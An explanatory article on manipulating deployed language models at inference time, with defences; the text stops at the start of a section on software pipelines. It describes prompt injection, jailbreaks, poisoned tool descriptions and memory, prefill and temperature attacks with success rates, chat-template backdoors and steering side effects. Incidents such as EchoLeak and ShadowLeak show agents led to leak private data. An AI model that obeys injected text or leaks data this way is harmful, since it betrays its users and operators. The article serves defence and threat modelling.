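# Inference-time manipulation of deployed language models: routes, stakes in security tools and automation, and defences

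## What inference-time manipulation is

Inference-time manipulation means changing a deployed language model's output through the text it receives or the way it runs, without changing the model itself. "Inference" means running a finished model, as opposed to training one. A job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV for an automated screener to read is attempting it, and so is a customer who tries to get a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions. Both only need the model to read their text and don't need access to the machines that hold it.

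### How a deployed model produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers questions. The context, which is all the text the model receives for a single response, changes from one answer to the next. Software assembles it from several sources. The system prompt usually comes first and contains standing instructions from the operator, the business running the service. Earlier turns of the conversation and the user's new message follow. Many services also add material that neither the operator nor the user wrote, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool.

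The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model passes the sequence through its layers, where a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Settings outside the weights also affect the result. For example, the temperature controls how readily the software picks a less likely token. A model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, is called an agent. It also produces its actions as tokens, which the surrounding software interprets as requests and carries out.

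Developers mark the source of each part of the context with role tags (system, user, tool) and train the model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a retrieved document. But this "instruction hierarchy" is a goal of training, as *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) points out, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Text from sources that deserve very different levels of trust ends up in one sequence of tokens and, according to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), goes through the same layers.

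Inference-time manipulation leaves a model's stored weights unchanged, so checking them against a trusted copy reveals nothing. Attacks that change the weights are a separate subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment. An attacker can poison training data, for instance by buying a web domain that a public dataset links to and replacing its pages. An attacker who can fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. An attacker might also publish a doctored model for others to build on. Each of these attacks changes the weights, and the fault is then present in every conversation. Backdoors belong to both categories, because the attacker plants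 a trigger during training and uses it later in an input.

### The main kinds

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's aims instead of its operator's or user's. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content that the model processes. David C gives an everyday example of indirect injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score how well a CV meets a job's requirements, and the candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter does not see this text, but the model reads it along with the work history and may act on it.

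That "may" matters when reading the research. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events. A detector can correctly flag a hidden sentence in a CV even if the model scores the CV fairly.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training should make it refuse. It usually breaks the model developer's rules, whereas a prompt injection goes against the wishes of whoever runs or uses the application. Usage of the two terms varies, and a single message can be both. Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaking as one kind of direct prompting attack.

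Evasion is older and needs no instruction. The attacker alters an input so that a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) mislabels it, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. Language models now do a lot of classifying, so they are open to both kinds of attack. A candidate might get past the CV screener with a hidden command, or by finding phrases that raise the score enough.

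Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and to 2004, when two groups showed that inputs could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two more groups independently worked out how to find such inputs efficiently for neural networks, and researchers learned that imperceptible changes to an image could change how a network labelled it. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first people mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker can be someone else. The paper demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. In Bing Chat, text hidden from the reader of a web page could steer the assistant summarising it. The paper argued more broadly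 that once a model retrieves outside material, processing untrusted data becomes comparable to running untrusted code.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers had seen data turn into code before. Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. A badly written website inserts visitors' form entries directly into its SQL commands, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can read or alter the records. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database treats the text only as a value, whatever it contains. Many sites adopted this fix late. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of such attacks in the 2010s.

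In a post of 8 December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection's likeness to SQL injection misleads people into expecting a similar fix. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to impose a distinction on a technology that has none. He therefore thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

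Nine months earlier, Vassilev and colleagues had called the underlying flaw "similar" to the one behind SQL injection. Both accounts attribute the flaw to the mixing of instructions and data in one channel, but they differ on whether it can be fixed in a similar way to SQL injection.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking in terms of code injection. The phrase goes back to Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at the computing company Tymshare. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no permission to write to the billing file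 named it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its owner and whoever was running it, and had no way to specify which it was using. His preferred solution was to use capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there.

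The CV screener resembles the compiler in that it has the recruiter's authority to pass candidates, and a candidate can use that authority by writing instructions to it. Hardy could fix the compiler because the customer's file name entered the program at a known point, where the right permission could be attached to it. In a language model, the recruiter's request and the candidate's text mix at every layer, so David C holds that a classical confused deputy can be fixed but a language model cannot.

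### What holds for the model alone

A language model outputs only next tokens, but it could in principle learn to treat text inside a tool tag as information and never as a command. Whether models have learned this is an empirical question.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how several models internally represent the role a text comes from. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on that activity. They then applied it to user messages from 200 real conversations, wrapped in the tool tag. In four models, the classifier still gave these messages an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text, and at most 20% of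 being tool output. The models' representation of role therefore depended more on the text's style than on its tag. The measure also predicted the success rate of 1,000 injection attempts against an agent, which rose from 2% where the injected command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. All four models had between 20 and 120 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to the largest models, but it is good evidence that role tags do not work as a boundary in the way a parameterised query does.

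One response is to build the label into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that the same word has one representation in an instruction and another in a document. The application decides which tokens are data, and an attacker can't change that by writing something in the document. Indirect injections succeeded on average 4.9% of the time on one benchmark and 36% on another, compared with 14.7% and 45% for models that had only delimiters and a written explanation of which part was which. The models were small and had not been trained specifically to resist attacks, and the tests covered only single exchanges.

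So David C's premise describes current designs but need not hold for all future ones. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) pursues the same goal by training models on typed blocks, in which an instruction should run only when an explicit call names it. The *ASIDE* experiments support his conclusion better than his premise, though, because they show that a model can encode which tokens are data and still follow instructions in them. In one modified model, Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens from the start of processing, yet 47% of attacks on the harder benchmark still worked, compared with about 50% without the change.

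Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the pessimism into a theorem. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is

P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, even the best guesser errs 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds, through attention, into the computations that decide on refusals and tool use, and that no finite amount of training can cover every way of encoding the same content. They conclude that a model with a single shared pipeline cannot guarantee that disguising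 an input will never change such a decision.

The proof is limited in two ways. Overlap is certain for single embeddings, because the word "write" has the same embedding in an instruction and in a CV. For deeper layers, whose representations reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee. It does not show how often attacks succeed, which is more useful to know when deciding whether to deploy a model.

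### What the system around the model can change

Pant and colleagues exempt one arrangement that is available today, in which something outside the model decides whether an action goes ahead. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) starts from this arrangement and treats the model as an untrusted component. It assumes that injections will sometimes work and examines whether the software around the model then carries out what the model proposes. For example, a stranger's email might lead an assistant to propose forwarding the user's files. Ordinary code that permits sending only to addresses the user has approved will block a new address, however persuasive the email was. This check is close to Hardy's remedy, but it is applied outside the deputy.

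In line with this, David C recommends fixed, non-AI safeguards on what a system can do. He quotes with approval a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* goes further, stating that most authorities see giving up language models as the only way to avoid such attacks. This conflates the injection with its consequences, because a system can deny a model the means to do a particular kind of damage even if the model can still be confused.

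Permission checks can't help much with the CV screener, because its job is to give a judgement. It may have no tools and no access to anything but the CV, but the candidate still gains if the score is too high.

Security work has many tasks of that kind. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Much of what the team reads is logs, which are records of events such as logins and web requests and can contain text that an outsider chose. Triage is the first sorting of alerts or files by how dangerous they look. An attacker who gets a triage model to rate an intrusion as harmless doesn't need to make it do anything else.

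## Mapping who can change what the model reads and how it generates

An outsider can mislead a triage model only through something they can change. Assessing any deployment therefore starts with a list of what can change and who can change it. The list covers every source of text the model reads, and the settings and files that affect its answers without appearing in that text.

### Where a change can enter

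The software draws each token of an answer from

p(next token | context, tokens so far)

Here p stands for probability and the bar means "given". With the weights fixed, people can still interfere in four places. They can write part of the context, supply some of the "tokens so far", which normally come from the model, or change how the software draws a token from p. Those with access to the running model can also alter the intermediate results that lead to p.

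The table orders the routes by the least access each one needs. A customer of the programming interface (API) sends requests to the model from their own software instead of through someone else's application.

| Least access needed | What that person can change | Place in the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to write text the model will read | Retrieved pages and documents, tool results, tool descriptions, stored memory | Context |
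| A user's access | The user's message | Context |
| An API customer's access | Earlier turns, the start of the answer, decoding settings | Context, tokens so far, the draw |
| An operator's or insider's access | The system prompt of a service that other people use | Context |
| Control of the machine or files that run the model | The chat template, activation steering | Context, the computation of p |

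An analyst can map a particular deployment by capturing one complete request as the model receives it, after every program has added its part. The analyst then marks the source of each stretch of text and traces it back to the people who can write to that source. The trace has to continue through storage, because a note in a customer database may have started as a stranger's email. Next, the analyst lists the settings and files that affect the run, and records each entry's legitimate purpose, since closing a route also removes that use. The map needs redoing whenever someone adds a tool, switches provider or replaces the model.

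Each entry should have the access level of its least trusted writer, wherever the text ends up. In several published attacks, a stranger's text reached a position the designers had reserved for the operator.

### Text that outsiders can write

Operators add web pages and documents to the context because the weights don't contain today's news or a company's own policies. Tool results also supply missing information, such as the current status of an order. Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or fill in a form may therefore be able to write part of the context. Outsiders can also write many log fields and text inside files and software packages. A company may run its own email tool and trust it completely, but the emails the tool returns still come from strangers.

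Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for manipulation. An agent needs to know what each tool does and what inputs it takes, so the software puts a description of every available tool into the context. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that run on other people's servers. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that whoever writes a description can use it to give the agent instructions. The user typically sees only a short version of the description that the model receives in full.

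In one experiment, Invariant Labs connected the coding agent Cursor to a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Instructions in the tool's description led Cursor to read the user's private login keys and a configuration file, and to send both to the tool's server as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input. A second experiment added a trusted email tool from another server, and showed that a malicious tool can do harm without the agent ever calling it. The adding tool's description made the agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

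A server can also change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommends showing users the whole description and pinning it, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved text and rejecting any other version. The company, which sells security products for agents, showed that the attacks can work on one program but did not measure how often they succeed. Suppliers have started to offer pinning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a test feature introduced in September 2026 records the tool list fetched from each server and keeps to that list when the customer sends the record back.

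Stored memory lets text from one session affect later ones. Agents keep notes on a user's preferences, a project's structure and past decisions so that the user doesn't have to repeat them. Researchers at Cisco found a way for an outsider to write such notes in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the version they tested, the software loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt. The attack began when a user asked the agent to set up a code project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. A script that ran during the installation then overwrote the memory files of all the user's projects and changed a global settings file.

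The changes survived new sessions and restarts. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended putting the key directly in the shared source code and gave no warning. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, calls the attack MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software security organisation OWASP. Help Net Security's interview with Habler, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), describes a single poisoned memory spreading between users and to subagents (helpers that an agent starts). The demonstration in Cisco's own account covers only one user's projects and sessions.

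Anthropic told Cisco that it regards the user of the machine, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. This position has some merit, since a script with the user's permissions could have stolen the key itself. But writing to memory gives the attacker lasting influence, because the user keeps getting bad advice from a trusted assistant after the script has finished. In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system prompt. That gives the notes less authority, but a map still has to record who could have written them.

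### The user's message

An operator can't close the user-message route, because the service exists to answer users' requests. This route carries direct injections and jailbreaks, as well as text that users paste in but didn't write.

Other software may be able to act as the user too. Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the assistant waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but did not check that a person had clicked. Any other browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had switched on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking. An entry for "the user" should therefore name every program that can submit a request in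 the user's place.

### What an API customer controls

An application usually sends the whole conversation to the model with every request. An API customer can therefore edit earlier turns and include answers the model never gave. Customers may have ordinary reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long one to save money.

Some APIs also let the customer write the beginning of the next answer, a feature called prefill. Developers use it to control format, for example by supplying the opening bracket of a data record so that the model continues with the data and adds no introduction. In the expression above, the customer has chosen the first of the "tokens so far", and the model draws only the rest. This matters for safety because a model that refuses usually does so in the first few tokens of its answer. If the supplied opening already agrees to the request, the model starts past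 the point where it would most likely have refused.

Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested this in 2026. The write-up mentions 11 models and lists results for ten. Each model received 420 probes that tried to obtain either malicious code or the system prompt. Three of the ten were behind an API that rejected the prefill, so the attack never reached them. The other seven all failed at least twice:

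| Model | Share of probes that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-instruct | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% |

These rates are averages over 14 variants of the attack, and an attacker who can retry needs only one success. But Do gives no rate for the same requests without a prefill, so the figures don't isolate the prefill's effect. Most of the successes came from variants that also used invented earlier turns. The models tested are also one or more generations old. *Sockpuppetting* (2026), in which Dotsinski and Eustratiadis introduced the technique, had reported much higher rates on small open models, including about 95% on one with 8 billion weights.

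Exposure depends on the provider as well as the model. OpenAI's own API blocks prefill, which an OpenAI engineer explained is "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Microsoft's Azure, however, accepted Do's prefilled requests to GPT-4o. Ollama, vLLM and TGI, three common programs for running a model on one's own servers, also accept prefill by default. The operator can block it with a simple check that rejects any request whose last message has the assistant's role. Do considers this harmless to normal use, although developers who relied on prefill for formatting will need a substitute.

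Anthropic withdrew prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. As a substitute, it offers structured outputs, which guarantee that an answer follows a format the developer defines. It has also restricted edits to earlier text. Recent Claude models reason before they answer, and the customer's software sends that reasoning back in later turns. Since 9 November 2026, Anthropic's API has rejected requests to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that send back reasoning but change the system prompt, the tools or a message that preceded it. The check does not cover requests that leave the reasoning out.

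Decoding settings affect the draw. The model gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose only two openings are possible, a refusal with a score of 4 and a compliant one with a score of 1. The model refuses about 95% of the time at T = 1 and about 82% of the time at T = 2, although the scores are the same. Two related settings, top_p and top_k, limit sampling to the most likely tokens.

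People have good reasons to raise the temperature, such as making stories more varied or collecting several different attempts at a problem and choosing the most common answer. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how this affects refusals in seven open models. They first ran each model in "greedy" mode, in which the software always takes the top-scoring token, and noted which of 2,650 prompts it refused. They then sampled answers at a temperature of 2.0. On average, the models still refused 91.9% of the prompts they had refused before. With ten attempts per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

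The test set included 1,350 prompts that a model should answer, so some of the lost refusals may have been mistakes. The gap between one attempt and ten still matters for a service that lets people press "regenerate". Howard and colleagues propose checking the first few greedy tokens before sampling. If they begin a refusal, the software finishes the greedy answer and returns it if it is still a refusal. Otherwise, it discards the greedy tokens and samples as usual. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2.2 to 4.3% to the typical response time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature, top_p or top_k other than the default.

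A visitor to a shop's website usually has none of this access, because the visitor only types into a text box and the shop's software builds the request. But if the application forwards whatever the browser sends, including role labels and settings, every visitor has the powers of an API customer.

### Operators and insiders

The system prompt gives an assistant its role, tone and rules. Anyone who edits the system prompt of a public service changes the answers that all its users receive, whereas an API customer who misuses the routes above changes only their own.

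This happened to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies to posts. Users who asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from editing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not say who made the change or how that person got past the review.

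In an earlier case, reported by Fortune (2025), xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said in February 2025 that an employee had added an instruction to Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. The instruction was to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users noticed it because they could read the prompt. Publishing a prompt can expose a bad edit in this way if the published version is the one in use.

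A third incident shows how an operator's change can give outsiders more influence. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In a statement carried by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the Grok team blamed an update to code that runs before the model, which it called "independent of the underlying language model". The team said old code had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. A separate post from Grok's account, quoted by Willison (2025), identified the instructions responsible. They told the bot to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to follow earlier posts in the thread. The operator's instructions had made the model imitate posts written by the public, so a reviewer should check the system prompt for any instruction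 to adopt the tone, views or directions of outsiders' text.

### Files and code that run the model

Some developers publish their models' weights so that others can run them. These open-weight models come with a chat template, a small program that turns a list of messages into the single sequence of tokens the model expects. The template adds role tags and formats requests to use tools. Many people download models as GGUF files, which hold both the compressed weights and the template. Volunteers make many of these files from the developer's original release.

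Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed the template in such files but not the weights. Their template checked the user's message for an ordinary phrase. If the phrase was present, the template inserted hidden instructions ahead of the operator's system prompt; otherwise it produced exactly the same text as the original. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared and stayed within about two percentage points of normal when it didn't.

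The hidden instructions also worked on agents. On AgentDojo, a test that combines everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking with attempted injections, three models carried out the attacker's goal in 61%, 69% and 19% of triggered cases. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Placing markers around untrusted text made no measurable difference, because the hidden instructions weren't in that text. The tests did not include a permission check outside the model. Such a check could still block a forbidden action, whatever the template had inserted.

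An attacker doesn't need access to the host's machine, even though the template runs there. The attacker only has to publish a file that the host later downloads. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and its security scans did not flag them. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, and neither committed to a fix.

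Deployers can protect themselves by extracting the template, which is readable text, and comparing it line by line with the developer's original. Fogel and colleagues call this impractical on a large scale because many organisations customise their templates, and every legitimate edit would be flagged. That objection applies mainly to a site that has to check everybody's files, since a single company can recognise its own edits. An attacker can disguise added code from a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns, but the extra lines will still show up in a comparison.

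A template can also contain safety instructions. When Fogel and colleagues added them to both the template and the system prompt, refusals of malicious prompts rose by 12.5% on average, and the models refused none of the harmless test questions.

Activation steering changes the computation inside the model. As the model processes the context, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list to them:

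h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v represents a trait such as flattery, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. One way to obtain v is to run the model on pairs of examples that differ only in whether they show the trait, then average the differences between their activations. Operators can use steering to make a model more truthful or less flattering without retraining it.

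A steering vector meant for one trait can affect others. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models towards traits with no explicit connection to refusal and tested them on 100 harmful requests. Depending on the model and the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the effect was usually below 15 points. But in one model with 14 billion weights, steering towards self-awareness raised the share of harmful requests answered unsafely from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

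The effect appears to depend on how a steering vector aligns with a direction in the activations that earlier research had associated with refusing. Li and colleagues found that one type of jailbreak succeeded more often with vectors pointing away from that direction and less often with vectors pointing towards it. This alignment accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five models, but for almost none in the smallest. *Steering Externalities* (2026) connects the effect to the start of the answer, where steering shifts probability from refusals to compliant openings. The harm may be avoidable. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) restored most of the model's safety by removing a single direction from a steering vector, with little loss of the intended effect.

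Steering requires access to the running model, and someone with that access could usually also replace the weights. Sabotage by this route is therefore less likely than an accident in which an operator steers a model to sound friendlier and doesn't check whether it still refuses what it should.

### A map for one support assistant

A furniture shop might run an open-weight model on its own servers to answer customers' questions. The assistant could look up orders, track deliveries through a courier's tool and read product reviews. It could also keep short notes on past conversations.

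In the table, "trusted" means the model may follow instructions in that input. "Facts only" means the assistant may rely on the content as information but should ignore any instructions in it. The order record has two rows because the shop's software writes the status and the customer types the delivery note. The model writes the notes on past conversations itself, but it bases them on what customers said, so they deserve no more trust than a customer's message.

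| Input | Place in the expression | Who can write it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Context | Staff with editing rights | Yes, if a second person approves every change |
| Description of the shop's order tool | Context | The shop's developers | Yes, with the same approval |
| Description of the courier's tool | Context | The courier, even after the shop has approved it | Only the version that the shop has read and pinned |
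| Customer's message | Context | The customer, anyone whose text the customer pastes, and software acting as the customer | Only for requests about the customer's own orders |
| Attached documents | Context | Anyone | No |
| Help articles | Context | The shop's staff | Facts only |
| Product reviews | Context | Anyone with an account | No |
| Order status and price | Context | The shop's software | Facts only |
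| Delivery note on the order | Context | The customer | No |
| Tracking result | Context | The courier | Facts only |
| Notes on past conversations | Context | The model, from customers' words | No |
| Earlier turns | Context | The customer and the model; also the browser, if the shop doesn't store the conversation itself | The customer's turns as for the customer's message; the model's turns only from the shop's stored copy |
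| Start of the answer | Tokens so far | The shop's software; also any visitor, if the server accepts role labels from the browser | Only if the server rejects prefilled answers from outside |
| Temperature and related settings | The draw | The shop's developers | Yes, if the server fixes the values |
| Chat template | Context | Whoever made the downloaded file, and the shop's administrators | Only after comparison with the developer's original |
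| Steering vector | The computation of p | The shop's administrators | None in use; test refusals again before adding one |

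## Judging the damage in customer service, office assistants and software pipelines

A map like the furniture shop's shows who can influence a model, but not how much harm they could do. That harm depends mostly on what the surrounding software lets the model read and change, and where it lets the model send information.

### Why the combination matters

Microsoft, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, divides the damage into theft of data and actions the user didn't intend. The two need different conditions:

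data theft = attacker's text + private data + a route to the attacker

unintended action = attacker's text + the power to change something

Prompt injection can make an assistant leak confidential data only if the assistant can read that data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the trifecta as the precondition for prompt injection attacks, but that is too broad, because an agent can obey an injected instruction to delete files without having private data or a way to send information out.

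An assistant could leak data from any of its private sources through any of its outgoing routes, so the possible leaks multiply as a deployment grows. Three sources and two routes make six possible leaks, and a third route adds three more. A team that approves tools one at a time can easily miss this.

The routes by which data can leave a system are also easy to overlook. Microsoft's list includes images whose web addresses contain the stolen data, which the user's browser sends when it loads the image automatically. The list also covers links for the user to click, tools that write to public places, and tool calls that an outsider can observe. A tool meant for reading can send information too. Willison (2026) described a test in which researchers extracted a user's name, home city and employer through the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages. The site's owner could work out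 the information from which pages Claude chose to visit. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links it found in pages it had fetched.

The damage also depends on who or what receives the output. A customer may rely on a false promise and expect the company to keep it. An employee might notice a strange answer but could use their full authority to act on a believable one. A program acts on any output in the format it expects, usually with nobody checking. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted components for automating software work, found that an outsider's text can do harm by influencing either an agent that has tools or output that a later script uses. Even a model with no tools can therefore cause an action if a script carries it out.

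### Customer service: promises the business didn't mean to make

In early 2026 the owner of a small online shop in the UK asked for legal advice on Reddit. A customer had persuaded the shop's chatbot to offer a 25% discount and then to raise it to 80%, on an order that dev.ua puts at £8,000. Hinojosa adds in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that this took about an hour and that the chatbot finally produced a coupon code. The shop's system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue. All of this comes from the owner's post.

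The chatbot could take orders but not set prices, which limited the damage to a cancelled sale and a legal threat. If the checkout had accepted any code the chatbot wrote, the customer would have received the discount automatically.

It is less clear whether the shop owed the customer anything. Hinojosa discusses the case under the doctrine of apparent authority, which can bind a business to the acts of someone it never authorised if its own conduct led others to reasonably believe that it had. A chatbot on the shop's website might create that belief, but a customer who spent an hour pushing for a bigger discount would find it harder to argue that the belief was reasonable.

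Air Canada had to pay a passenger because of something its chatbot said. WFTV reports that he bought tickets after the chatbot told him he could get a bereavement discount, which the airline then refused. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's arguments that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's claims and that another page of its website stated the policy correctly. The ruling shows that chatbot errors can cost businesses money, but the passenger had asked an honest question, so it doesn't show that someone who manipulates a chatbot can collect.

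An earlier case of manipulation did even less damage. In late 2023, visitors found that the sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, ran on ChatGPT. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, they got it to write code and explain the Communist Manifesto. One visitor got it to promise a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The screenshots spread widely and embarrassed the dealership, but no one is known to have bought a car at that price.

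### Office assistants: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal some of this material by sending an employee a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several defences in turn:

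1. The email read like ordinary business correspondence, so the classifier that Microsoft used to detect injections let it through.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search put the email into the context along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter removed outside links written in one format but missed another.
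4. The employee's software tried to load the image. It accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The service passed the stolen details to the attacker's server.

The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or approve anything. The victim did still have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email.

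Copilot changed nothing during the attack and could not send email by itself. Information could still reach outsiders through the chat window, which loaded images automatically. A reviewer who looked only at Copilot's tools might have missed this route.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score measures the loss at a particular company, which would depend on what its employees could open.

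Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything, and the details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. It worked on a widely used product, but it was a demonstration, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot has since started removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content.

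Requiring approval for some actions would not have stopped EchoLeak. Microsoft says that Copilot in Outlook can draft an email but the user must approve and send it. This blocks theft through email, but EchoLeak used a different route that required no approval.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address and visit it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the service's own computers, so an employer monitoring its staff's browsers and laptops might not have seen it.

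### Software pipelines: Amazon Q Developer

Programmers give coding agents permission to run commands because much of the agents' work is running programs and editing files, but that permission also lets the agents destroy things.

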